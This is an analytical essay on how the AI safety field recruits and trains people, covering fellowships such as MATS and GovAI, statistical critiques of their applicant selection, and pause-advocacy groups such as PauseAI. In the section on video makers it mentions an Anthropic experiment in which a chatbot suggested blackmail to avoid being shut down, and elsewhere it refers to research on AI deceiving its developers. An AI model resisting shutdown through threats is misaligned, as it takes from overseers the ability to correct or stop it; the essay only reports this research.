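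Fellows at AI companies give up some independence. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed the company's papers, mostly for how they would look, and that researchers avoided projects they expected to have trouble publishing. This account covers employees at one company, and fellows elsewhere may have more freedom. Still, a newcomer who hopes for a job has reason to avoid projects that would embarrass the company, even if nobody asks them to.

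The Future of Life Institute instead trained newcomers inside universities, from 2021 funding doctoral students and postdocs who worked on AI governance and what it calls existential safety. It did not accept applications in autumn 2026. The institute's *Fellowships* describes this as a pause to "reassess its direction for the future" and gives no date for a decision. The institute praises its past fellows and gives no sign that it thinks the programme failed. Students have, for now, lost one of the few sources of funding for a safety doctorate, while the short programmes outside universities are expanding.

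### What newcomers work on

In December 2026 Pranjal Garg, who had spent months applying to such programmes, collected the projects and mentor streams on the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* labels each one with its research themes. Garg regards each project as a bet on what the next researchers should know. Counting projects is a sensible way to see which themes the programmes favour, but it can't show how many people work on each one, since a single entry may be a MATS stream with five fellows or an AI Safety Camp project with a whole team.

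SPAR's 137 projects for spring 2026 ranged from one at Berkeley on detecting signs of deception inside a model before it acts to one on what the regulation of other industries could teach companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. But *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* estimates that more than 80% of full-time technical safety researchers do empirical work, mostly experiments on language models, and finds that most fellowship teams do too. A mathematician who wants to work on theory has fewer mentors to choose from.

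Of the subjects in Garg's findings, mechanistic interpretability has caused the most argument. Its researchers study the internal parts of a neural network to work out how it produces its answers. According to Transformer, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest "misguided" and blamed it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grant-makers close to them. In a 2024 paper, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academics who work on language models, attributed the interest to more ordinary causes: students' need for advisers, free pizza, and funders' need for people to fund.

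MATS's selection process already slightly disadvantaged interpretability in winter 2024-25. Its advisers accepted a smaller share of the mentor applicants who worked on interpretability than of those who worked on testing models or on controlling models that might misbehave. The accepted interpretability mentors' share of fellows was somewhat larger than their share of mentor places, which partly offset this.

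Leading interpretability teams have since changed direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind in December 2025, describes their move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards problems whose solutions would directly help safety. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic, towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within about 18 months. Nanda also mentors at MATS, so a change of direction at DeepMind can reach new researchers within a cohort or two, while a university department would usually take longer to change what it teaches.

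Because of that speed, a fellow who joined in 2024 to do the older kind of interpretability found the leading teams moving on within two years. General skills in running experiments should remain useful, and probably matter more to a first employer than the topic. But newcomers can't easily judge whether a popular subject will still be popular when the fellowship ends, so they have to rely on mentors who chose that subject themselves.

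Another complaint is that the programmes steer too many people into research of any kind. *AI safety’s talent pipeline is over-optimised* argues that almost all entry programmes are for researchers, even though people in the field broadly agree that other careers are more neglected. A field with hundreds of new researchers a year also needs people to manage them, raise money and talk to officials. Some organisers have begun to respond. In 2026 MATS opened a track for people who want to found organisations or do field-building, and GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, is recruiting for a London track in communications, operations and programme management.

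### Where policy fellows work

Policy fellowships differ mainly in whether the fellow works inside government or writes about it from outside. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, puts fellows inside government. It chooses people who know about AI, biotechnology or another new technology, trains them in how Washington works and helps them find a host, which may be a federal agency, a congressional office or a policy institute. Fellows stay for up to two years and do work assigned by the host. Horizon generally pays for it, so an office with a small budget can get an expert it could not otherwise afford.

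Congress has accepted outside money for such staff since the science fellowships of 1973. House ethics rules require a fellowship to be mainly educational, and an office may not give a fellow duties that benefit the sponsor, beyond what the fellow learns. This rule is fairly clear for an engineer on leave from an aircraft manufacturer, but it is much harder to apply when the sponsor is a foundation that sells nothing but wants Congress to take a particular danger seriously.

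GovAI began at Oxford and now runs fellowships in Britain and Washington. Open Philanthropy has been one of its main funders. Fellows spend about three months on a supervised research project rather than working in a government office, according to GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) and *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026). GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025) describes the projects as the fellows' own choice. Fellows can publish proposals that no member of Congress would endorse, but they have to persuade officials to read them.

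The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which started inside Rethink Priorities, also trains people in policy research. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists 28 people, ten of them senior fellows. The group includes a serving Marine Corps pilot, a former deputy assistant secretary of the Army, a British diplomat, a German local politician and a second-year undergraduate from North Carolina. One senior fellow works for the UK's AI Security Institute. IAPS does not place fellows in government offices, but some already work in government and can use what they learn in their jobs.

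The programmes are also closely connected. At least six of the 28 people listed had already been through MATS, GovAI, a student group or something similar, and one is a co-director of the Georgia Tech group. A student can now move from a campus group to a policy institute within a network that the same few donors support.

### Donor-funded staff in Washington

In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding, through Horizon, the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and policy institutes. Some were in Senate offices working on AI legislation, and others had gone to the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments. Open Philanthropy had run an earlier version of the fellowship itself and had set aside nearly $3 million for Horizon's first group.

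The critics Bordelon cited feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to speculative disasters and away from harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination. They also suspected that the preferred remedy, licensing the most advanced models, would protect the leading companies from competitors. The donors had ties to those companies. Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, had sat on OpenAI's board and was married to Anthropic's president.

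Horizon replied that it was independent and nonpartisan and did not place fellows in order to pursue particular policies. Fellows answered to the offices where they worked. No office has to take a fellow, and a senator's chief of staff can ignore or dismiss one.

That reply answers the charge that a donor was giving orders, but it is weaker on the donor's power to decide which subjects have experts. If one foundation pays for ten AI specialists and nobody pays for specialists in housing or labour law, Congress will get more detailed advice on AI, even if every fellow is neutral. Haas described experts gaining influence this way, by taking government posts until their view of the problem becomes routine. Horizon can have this effect without screening for a belief in catastrophic risk, because people with that belief are more likely to apply.

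The reporting was strongest on who paid the fellows and where they worked. It gave much less evidence that any fellow had changed a bill. Licensing, the idea that drew the most suspicion, already had a prominent supporter in OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had proposed it to the Senate that May. Some senators would have been interested in it without any fellows.

That December Politico reported that RAND, which had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. It also reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other technology companies were supporting another group of AI fellows in the Senate, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which makes Horizon look less unusual. Congress had too few AI experts, and everyone willing to supply them had an interest in the outcome. Larger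 staff budgets would reduce Congress's reliance on all such fellowships, whereas banning one sponsor would leave more of the placements to the others.

The dispute became more partisan after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, publicly attacked the network of groups funded by effective altruist donors. Horizon continued to recruit, and a member of Georgia Tech's student group won a place in 2025-26. But Horizon has more to lose from such attacks than a research programme does, because it depends on offices from both parties wanting its fellows.

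### Training outside the universities

David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed research on AI catastrophe as "very fringe". Saphra compared their suspicion to what people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". A student who wanted to work on the subject in 2015 might not have found a supervisor. The field therefore built its own training, funding and places to publish, and Transformer argues that it lost some useful checks by doing so.

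Some specific evidence supports the complaint. Researchers in natural language processing, an older academic field that studies how computers handle language, say that newcomers to interpretability ignore their conferences and "rediscover" existing methods. The structure of a fellowship makes this mistake easy. At most stages, the mentor has an hour a week, the research manager may not have a technical background, and the fellow has 12 weeks in total. None of them has much time to read the older literature.

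Shared social circles add to the risk. In a 2025 paper, a group of critics pointed out that the people who write about AI systems deceiving their developers are mostly a small set of overlapping authors. They compared this work with research in the 1970s on whether apes could learn language, when enthusiastic scientists read too much into the animals' signs. They argued that a danger this serious deserves more careful evidence. Transformer is itself connected to the network through its main funder, Coefficient Giving, so its criticism is harder to dismiss as hostility from outside.

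Defenders of the fellowships argue that universities were too slow. A doctorate can take six years, so someone who expects AI to match human abilities within two has little reason to start one. Training an advanced model also costs far more than a department can pay. Marius Hobbhahn, who went through MATS and now runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time given the pace of AI development. Overworked peer reviewers in computer science have also been handing papers to chatbots.

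This is a good argument for short fellowships but a weaker one for avoiding outside review, because a fellow can post a paper online the day it is finished and still send it to a conference, as many do. Of the 36 fellows who stayed on for MATS's spring 2024 extension, 75% published their results as a paper, a blog post or code. Conferences accepted 57% of those results, so about 15 of the 36 fellows, or two in five, had work pass outside review. That is respectable for people in their first year or so of research, and it suggests the field is willing to have its work checked.

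Not all the recruits are young people from the same circles. PIBBSS, a summer fellowship that looks for ideas from other disciplines, reported in 2024 that its fellows were becoming more senior and producing more sophisticated results as a consequence. One mentor ranked a fellow's interpretability paper at about the 70th percentile for the subject, though the fellowship chose that example itself and a mentor is not a neutral judge. But established academics who join such a programme have colleagues and reputations elsewhere, so they are better placed to disagree.

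The argument that the field is insular is stronger when applied to the people who make the decisions. In 2024 MATS's donors included Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, all with roots in the same community. Its advisers came from safety organisations and grant-makers, and they chose the mentors, who then chose the fellows. Professors also pick doctoral students who resemble them, but a student rejected by one department can try fifty others with different funders and different ideas about what is worth studying. Other AI safety programmes often share MATS's donors, and some share its mentors.

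Much of the original reason for staying outside academia has also gone. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science, with no shortage of students. A newcomer in 2026 has a better chance of finding a supervisor than one in 2015, though money for a doctorate may be harder to find while the Future of Life Institute reconsiders its fellowships. The short programmes could also get outside review without slowing down. MATS already uses double-blind review when deciding on extensions, and it could ask a few academics with no connection to the field to read the same plans.

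## How programmes choose among applicants

MATS now rejects more than nine in ten applicants, and student groups turn people away when they run short of facilitators. Such strict selection makes sense only if an application predicts who will do well. Two student groups tested this on their own introductory courses and got partly different results.

### Interviews at Yale and the London School of Economics

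Yale's effective altruism group used to keep its course small and selective, and advised other groups to do the same. Its organisers interviewed applicants, scored them from 1 to 5 on six qualities, and admitted roughly the top 15. They then noticed that a couple of people who had barely got in had become extremely engaged.

They went back over four courses and ranked the participants in each (at most 17 people) by how involved they later became, from dropping out for good to becoming president of the group. They then compared this order with the order of the interview scores using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

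| Yale course | People interviewed | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 | 22 | −0.23 | −0.75 to 0.50 |
| Autumn 2019 | 30 | 0.10 | −0.37 to 0.69 |
| Spring 2020 | 22 | 0.01 | −0.67 to 0.66 |
| Summer 2020 | 40 | −0.07 | −0.60 to 0.51 |

The organisers concluded that they had no evidence that their scores worked. They decided to accept everyone who completed the application, came to the interview, had the time and didn't seem opposed to the ideas. If more than 30 people qualified, the rest would be guaranteed places on a later course. This was sensible, because interviews take a lot of time. But all four intervals include a correlation of 0.5, which would be very good for any selection method, so the data can't show that the scores were useless. The ranking also favoured people who enjoyed running a club. Someone who changed career because of the course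 but disliked the group's social life would have ranked near the bottom.

The effective altruism society at the London School of Economics repeated the exercise on a course for which it had rejected about 60% of applicants. It had too few facilitators for individual interviews, so it assessed applicants in video calls of four to six people, where they discussed an article, estimated a quantity such as the number of piano tuners in London, and debated a moral trade-off. It also scored written applications for altruism, career prospects, open-mindedness, commitment and knowledge of effective altruism.

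As at Yale, the total score did not predict engagement with the group, but it did predict how well people contributed to the course discussions. A total one standard deviation higher went with a discussion score 0.72 standard deviations higher, and the interview accounted for nearly all of this. Better written applications went with less engagement, and the society could not explain why.

The interview probably predicted how well applicants did in the course discussions because it asked them to do much the same thing. Facilitators also scored both the interviews and the discussions, so a good first impression could have raised both scores. The society suggested giving the interview almost all the weight when choosing future applicants.

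The society had very little data, however. Its total score had an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations on overall performance, significant only at the lenient 10% level, which by the usual formulas implies about ten participants. The society also reported that its six separate scores explained 69% of the variation in performance, against 35% for the total. But with ten people, six columns of random numbers would explain about two-thirds of the variation on average, so the 69% is little evidence that the separate scores predict performance.

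BlueDot Impact's application ratings also had mixed results. Its *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* reports that facilitators recommended 11% of the people whose applications were rated "strong yes" and 5% of the others, but the ratings did not predict who would complete a successful project or be highly engaged.

### Why admitted people are a poor test

These comparisons mostly cover people whom the programme had already selected, so they suffer from range restriction. Among professional basketball players, height may not predict well who plays best, because all of them are tall. Height still matters when a coach chooses players from a wider pool.

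Suppose that application scores have a correlation of 0.15 with later performance among the people a programme admitted, and that scores vary twice as widely among all applicants. Among those admitted, scores account for 2.25% of the variation in performance (0.15 squared), and other factors account for 97.75%. Doubling the spread of scores quadruples their part from 2.25 to 9, while the other part stays at 97.75. Scores then account for 9 parts out of 106.75, or 8.4%. The square root of that gives a correlation of about 0.29 among all applicants, nearly double the 0.15 among those admitted.

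In general, if *r* is the correlation among the people admitted and *u* is how many times more widely scores vary among all applicants, the corrected correlation is

*ur* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1)).

The formula assumes that performance has a linear relationship with the application score, so an extra point predicts the same gain at the bottom of the scale as at the top. It also assumes that performance varies equally widely around that line at every score, and that the programme selected people on this score alone.

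Correcting for range restriction makes a correlation larger but can't change its sign. With the same doubling, Yale's 0.10 would become about 0.20, and its 0.01 would still be close to zero. For its two spring courses, Yale admitted most of the people it interviewed, so range restriction should have been mild, yet the correlations were −0.23 and 0.01. Small samples were probably a bigger problem for Yale than range restriction.

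Following up rejected applicants doesn't fully solve the problem, because taking the course may make people more engaged. The Yale organisers knew of only about three rejected applicants who later got involved, and all three had reapplied and taken the course. A programme could separate the effect of the course from that of selection by admitting a few people at random from across the range of scores and following up everyone, but it would have to turn away some applicants it liked.

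### How MATS selected fellows in summer 2026

Far more data exist for MATS. MATS (2026), dated 10 May 2026, is a collection of 31 short analyses of applications to five cohorts. It is unsigned and has a separate web address from MATS's own site. According to staff profiles on MATS's site, Sanyu Rajakumar runs the application process, and Bret Homer, who has a doctorate in industrial-organizational psychology, which includes the study of hiring, is head of fellow selection.

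Neither profile mentions the analysis. It draws on detailed applicant records and refers to a "Sanyu-side" step for labelling references, so it very probably comes from inside MATS, but its authorship is unconfirmed. Its technical notes cite a CLAUDE.md file, which normally holds instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, so an AI agent probably did some of the work. Several of its written summaries don't match the tables beside them, and the tables are more reliable.

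Summer 2026 was the first time MATS reviewed applications centrally; before that, each mentor stream had mostly reviewed its own. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 2,203 applicants. In the first stage, they described their background and motivation, and a language model screened out the roughly 10% who clearly fell short. In the second, a language model graded each person's materials against written marking schemes, and 804 people advanced. The summary's figure of about 600 appears to cover only the empirical track. In the last stage, applicants chose streams and mentors ranked the candidates. At least one stream ranked 189 people, and MATS made 126 offers in total.

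The second stage did most of the cutting. For the empirical track, MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* gives this formula:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Half of technical execution was machine learning engineering, 30% was software engineering and 20% was mathematics, so mathematics made up 7% of the total. MATS left the research score unchanged if the applicant's past research was directly relevant to the streams, but multiplied it by 0.85 if the research was in an adjacent area and by 0.60 if it was distant. If two applicants both get 4 for research and 3 for everything else, the one who studied language models ends up with 3.5 and the one who studied river ecology ends up with 2.7. That is a big penalty in a field whose members say they want ideas from other disciplines, though the ecologist may need longer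 than 12 weeks to become useful.

A single selection formula can't suit every mentor. According to MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, interpretability streams favoured mathematics and relevant research, while streams on controlling AI systems favoured software engineering and soft skills.

The analysis tests the score by measuring how often a randomly chosen applicant ranked by at least one stream had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant ranked by none. Guessing would give 50%. The figure is 82% among all 1,683 empirical applicants, but only 68% among the 791 in the last stage. (B1 gives 638 empirical applicants in the last stage, probably because it leaves out people let in as exceptions.) Part of the drop occurs because scores vary less among applicants who have already been selected by score. The 82% is also partly circular, because mentors hardly ever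 saw the applicants whom the score had eliminated. The 68% is therefore the fairer figure, and it suggests that the score helps a little with the final choice.

### A language model as grader

The language model also assessed whether each applicant suited particular streams. MATS's *A7 — How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* covers 9,143 applicant-stream pairings, of which 257 ended with the stream ranking the applicant. The model had recommended 97.7% of those 257, but it had also recommended 91% of all the pairings. Streams ranked 3.0% of the applicants it recommended to them, barely more than the 2.8% they ranked overall.

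The model's stronger recommendations were more informative. Streams ranked 5.9% of the applicants it rated "strong advance" and 0.7% of those it advised rejecting. The mentors could see this advice, so some may have followed it. These figures don't measure how many good applicants the model removed in the first two stages, because no mentor compared those applicants with the rest.

Central grading lets MATS judge 2,200 people by one standard, which dozens of busy mentors could not do. But a mistake about one kind of applicant can affect every stream at once. When streams reviewed their own applicants, someone whom one mentor underrated might still have impressed another.

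Applicants may not use language models unless a particular test allows it, and MATS says it may disqualify those who break this rule. MATS's *B7 — Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that detection software still flagged at least one answer from 37% of the applicants it checked. Streams ranked 5.1% of applicants whose answer about their reasoning on AI risks was flagged, and 9.7% of those whose answer to that question looked human. One possible explanation is that weaker applicants rely more on language models. But the software also makes mistakes, and MATS warns that these may particularly affect non-native English speakers who use AI to polish their own writing.

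### What predicted mentors' ratings

The most useful comparison is with mentors' ratings of fellows during the programme, because getting through selection does not guarantee good research. The analysis includes these ratings for earlier cohorts, but those for summer 2026 did not exist yet.

MATS ran its tenth cohort in summer 2026. Its paper *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examines a commercial coding test that applicants took. *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines the test with education, technical background and, for the later two cohorts, reviewers' scores for criteria such as publications and research independence.

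| Cohort | How often the admitted applicant had the higher coding score | Correlation of coding score with mentors' ratings | Variation in ratings that application data explained | Fellows in the last calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 71% | −0.11 | 8% | 57 |
| Eighth | 70% | −0.18 | 34% | 67 |
| Ninth | 78% | 0.02 | 26% | 55 |

Coding test scores predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them. Across the three cohorts combined, the correlation between scores and ratings was about −0.09, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.23 to 0.05, which rules out a strong positive relationship among the fellows.

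The analysis goes further than the evidence in recommending that the test be dropped or given less weight. MATS did not select on coding scores alone, so the range-restriction formula doesn't apply. Someone admitted with a low coding score probably had another strength, such as an excellent publication record, while a brilliant coder could get in with less. Among the people admitted, these trade-offs can hide a real advantage of coding skill or even make it look harmful. The test might still be good for identifying applicants who would struggle to run experiments at all.

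According to the summary, application data explain "at most ~25%" of the variation in ratings, but its own table gives 34% and 26% for two of the three cohorts. Like the LSE result, those two figures are probably too high, because the calculations used seven to nine predictors on 55 to 67 people and so fit some of the noise. A standard correction lowers the figure to about 25% for the eighth cohort, between 12% and 15% for the ninth, and almost zero for the seventh. The seventh cohort's data didn't include reviewers' scores, which suggests that people reading an application learn more from it than the test results and degrees show.

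The ratings are another problem. Mentors scored fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. In MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single general factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in these four scores. The analysis calls this a halo effect, in which a mentor who likes a fellow rates everything about them highly. But some fellows may be better at all four things, and the two explanations can't be separated with this data. Mentors may also differ in how generous they are, so one mentor's 7 may be another's 8, and no application could predict that difference.

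The analysis also looks at outcomes that don't depend on a mentor's impression, such as later publications. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* finds that application data predicted moderately well which fellows went on to publish. But it tested the predictions on the same small groups of fellows used to derive them, which makes them look more accurate than they are. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* finds a weaker relationship, a correlation of just 0.05, between MATS's score and an independent engineering test. Applicants to a large stream run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI researchers take the five-hour test at home, and 87 people completed it for summer 2026. All 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, so the relationship among all applicants could be much stronger.

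Other professions have similar trouble. *A Critical Disconnect*, by Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues, found that the factors used to select trainee emergency doctors at five programmes did not correlate with their performance as interns. Better selection may also matter less than programmes hope. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* shows that average mentor ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across four successive cohorts, although MATS had changed its selection process during that time. But mentors may have raised their standards as the fellows improved.

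### References and agreement from inside the field

MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* shows that mentors ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of the rest. A good reference from someone who knows the work is useful evidence, and applicants who have one have usually done something in the field already. But a talented physicist at a university with no AI safety group can't easily get one, even though MATS doesn't require experience in the field.

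The reference seems to predict performance less well. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* finds that, in the ninth cohort, mentors rated the 32 fellows with such a referee 0.33 points higher than the others. Once the analysis accounted for reviewers' scores, knowing about the referee did not improve the prediction. Nine fellows with referees from sciences outside AI had the highest average ratings. That group is too small to prove much, but its results give MATS no reason to be wary of outsiders.

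A mentor's knowledge of an applicant can also outweigh the score. According to MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, 14 of 23 applicants who had trained with Neel Nanda missed the second-stage cut-off, and mentors still ranked eight of those 14. Nanda runs a separate selection process, which probably accounts for most of these cases. A mentor who has seen someone work for weeks may well have better information than the score provides, but few applicants get the chance to show a mentor their work for that long.

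Returning applicants also did better than first-timers. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-timers. Among empirical applicants in the last stage, the figures were 25.9% and 14.6%. The analysis reports a narrower gap there, which is true of the ratio, but the difference grows from 9 to about 11 percentage points. Returning applicants may have improved, or weaker applicants may not have reapplied.

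The most direct selection on opinion came from MATS, which asked applicants to rank AI risks and scored how closely each answer matched a reference ordering. In *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 3.8% of the people in the bottom fifth on this question and 15.1% of those in the top fifth. The number of kinds of AI safety activity that applicants listed had little relation to whether mentors ranked them. The analysis calls the risk question an effective screen, but it measures effectiveness by whom the mentors chose. If the mentors and the reference ordering are wrong in the same way, the question will appear to work while filtering out people who might have noticed the mistake.

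Some people want MATS to select harder for commitment, including Chris Ackerman in a memo cited by the analysis. They argue that a skilled fellow who doesn't care about the danger may take the best-paid offer and help make AI more capable. But a good engineer can build useful research tools without sharing the field's forecasts, and applicants can learn to give the expected answers. It might be better to ask applicants for the strongest argument against their own ranking of the risks, which would test understanding without rewarding agreement.

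Selecting for prior engagement also reduces the difference a programme makes, because the keenest applicants might have entered the field anyway. Some of the Yale organisers' peers had used long application forms to deter people who might drop out, but shortened them after considering this.

Engagement with effective altruism may matter less in ordinary hiring. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) examined 492 applicants for eight of its jobs. Those who had attended a major effective altruism conference or read a book on the subject were somewhat more likely to advance, but the relationship was noisy, and CEA advised against using engagement as a strong filter.

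Wagner, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that hiring for "culture fit" in practice rewards familiarity with particular forum threads and thought experiments, and unintentionally shuts out Black applicants. MATS's data on race are too incomplete to test the claim. On gender, MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* shows similar success rates in summer 2026, 8.3% for men and 7.0% for women. Women were about a third of the applicants who gave their gender, so most of the imbalance was already present among applicants.

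Programmes may soon share more of their judgements about applicants. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* proposes that fellowships write letters of recommendation for promising people they reject, so that other fellowships can spend less time reviewing them. Such a letter would help someone who narrowly missed a place at MATS. But if other programmes came to expect these letters, an applicant whom MATS had misjudged would be at a disadvantage elsewhere too.

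## Campaign and protest groups since 2023

Several groups now campaign for governments to pause the development of the most advanced AI or strictly limit it. They think politicians will act only when enough voters visibly care, so they need large numbers of supporters. Research fellowships turn most applicants away, but these groups also recruit people with no technical training, who can march, write to a legislator or run a local meeting.

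### A volunteer's path through PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 with a server on the chat platform Discord. It now has national groups in more than fifteen countries and demands a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, secured by a binding international treaty. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders and approach. The fullest account of the international body, often called PauseAI Global, is *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a fundraising post by da Rui and PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes. The post does not cover PauseAI US.

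A maths teacher who volunteers for PauseAI in Australia says they have no connections, technical skills or capital. The teacher read about AI risk online, discussed it privately, joined PauseAI and became a founding director of its Australian non-profit. In early 2025 the teacher began emailing politicians and sometimes got a meeting. The teacher thinks 50 people close to politicians would do much better, but that nobody in that position in Australia is raising the subject.

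About 200 people a month apply to volunteer with PauseAI. Some find it through Discord or a flyer, and it has also had a Google grant worth $10,000 a month in advertising. The next step is usually a local group. In Germany, a full-time volunteer plans a new group's first event with people in the city, then travels there to help them hand out flyers. The group joins a monthly call with the other groups, and the national chapter tries to make sure the group could survive its leader's departure. Some groups elsewhere have closed because one or two people moved away or got busy.

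Training happens mainly at conferences called PauseCon. At the first, in 2025, dozens of volunteers learned about organising, advocacy and the technical side of AI governance, then distributed flyers and held a protest. A later conference in Brussels drew about eighty people from fifteen countries. Some of them founded a Belgian group within weeks.

A new volunteer might start with Activoice, a tool for sending a personalised email to a representative in under a minute. More experienced volunteers meet politicians in person, and the German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. Chapter leaders are supposed to teach others to do the work and help the best of them become leaders. This is organising in Han's sense, and da Rui and Fournes cite both Han's work and McAdam's study of Freedom Summer in support of it.

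### Marches and joint campaigns

PauseAI's first protest, in May 2023, attracted a handful of people. On 28 February 2026, more than 300 people marched through London from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta, according to PauseAI (2026). They asked the heads of the leading AI companies to publicly support a pause. PauseAI UK organised the march with Pull the Plug and other groups, some of which care mainly about harms that AI is already causing.

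At about the same time, twelve national groups ran PauseAI's first joint campaign, aimed at an international AI summit in India. Supporters sent thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. The campaign showed that the groups could act together, though sending a one-minute email is weak evidence of commitment. Activoice also gave PauseAI its first count of participants.

A second joint campaign used fear of losing jobs to start conversations about catastrophic risk. The French chapter was the most active, organising demonstrations in three cities, a public survey that *Le Monde* covered and more than 1,000 emails to decision-makers. It has over a hundred paying members and pays its own staff, and da Rui and Fournes call it PauseAI's first self-sustaining chapter.

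### PauseAI's finances after October 2026

PauseAI did all this on less than $600,000 in three years. Kairos announced $50 million over two years for student groups and related programmes, more than eighty times PauseAI's total. In mid-2026, da Rui and Fournes warned that PauseAI's money would run out in October. They wanted $300,000 a year to keep going and about $1 million to grow.

The British chapter had a more urgent funding problem. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that the global organisation could fund it only until the end of June. Fournes told a worried reader that a newly promised donation should keep PauseAI going for two more months, and that it would go back to relying on volunteers if the money ran out.

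PauseAI was still active after October, and on 21 November it led a march from the BBC's headquarters in London to Downing Street. Anadolu Agency's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* puts the turnout at hundreds, while CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* reports about a thousand, most of them young. Volunteers could have organised the march without paid staff, so it is weak evidence about PauseAI's finances. Four days later, Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, still described such groups as very underfunded. Vael Gates founded one of them, so this view is informed but not neutral.

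PauseAI argues that a movement must exist before a crisis suddenly makes people care, because nobody can build one in a week. Later in 2026, a resignation set off a burst of public interest in AI safety, and Fournes urged everyone in the field to drop their work for a few days and contact journalists and politicians. But Fournes also said that PauseAI and similar groups lacked the capacity to do everything that was needed.

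### Three other ways to recruit

Encode recruits school and university students. Sneha Revanur founded it in California in 2020, at age 15, to oppose a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk-assessment algorithms. Students started chapters at their own schools, and within a few years the group had hundreds of members in about thirty countries. They could join over a problem that already affected them, such as biased software or fake sexual images of classmates, and learn to lobby by doing it. Encode later built a professional staff and also took up the risks of advanced AI. Like university chapters, school chapters are vulnerable because their leaders graduate.

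ControlAI, a British non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligent AI, pays established video makers to help it reach the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that all the videos on ControlAI's own channel received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration received 1.6 million. An episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million.

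Other organisations are training video makers. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of their output in that time concerned AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects. Popular videos can distort the subject. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel on AI risk, made one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a change based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views.

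Humans in Control (HIC), which Gates founded in January 2026, is building local chapters across the United States before the 2028 presidential election. It concentrates on states that vote early in the primaries, where volunteers can question candidates who have not yet settled their views on AI. Paid staff recruit and train volunteer leaders, who each recruit a team. HIC calls this a "snowflake" model, and it resembles the neighbourhood teams of Obama's 2012 campaign. Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, took over from Gates as director in August.

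HIC consists of two legal entities, one for education and training and the other for work with candidates that the first can't legally fund. The atomic scientists had to improvise a similar division in 1946. HIC accepts donations from employees of the leading AI companies, but not from their founders or top executives.

### Who comes back

The groups' own figures fall quickly as the commitment rises, from video views to signatures to volunteers.

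| What people did | Number |
|---|---|
| Watched the SciShow episode sponsored by ControlAI | 1.8 million views |
| Joined PauseAI's Discord server | More than 2,000 |
| Marched in London in February 2026 | More than 300 |
| Reliably turn up for PauseAI UK | About 100 |
| Give PauseAI UK over three hours a month | About 20 |

The last two figures come from *One year of PauseAI UK*. PauseAI UK had roughly one regular volunteer for every fifteen people at the February march, but some of the marchers came with other groups, so the two figures don't cover the same set of people.

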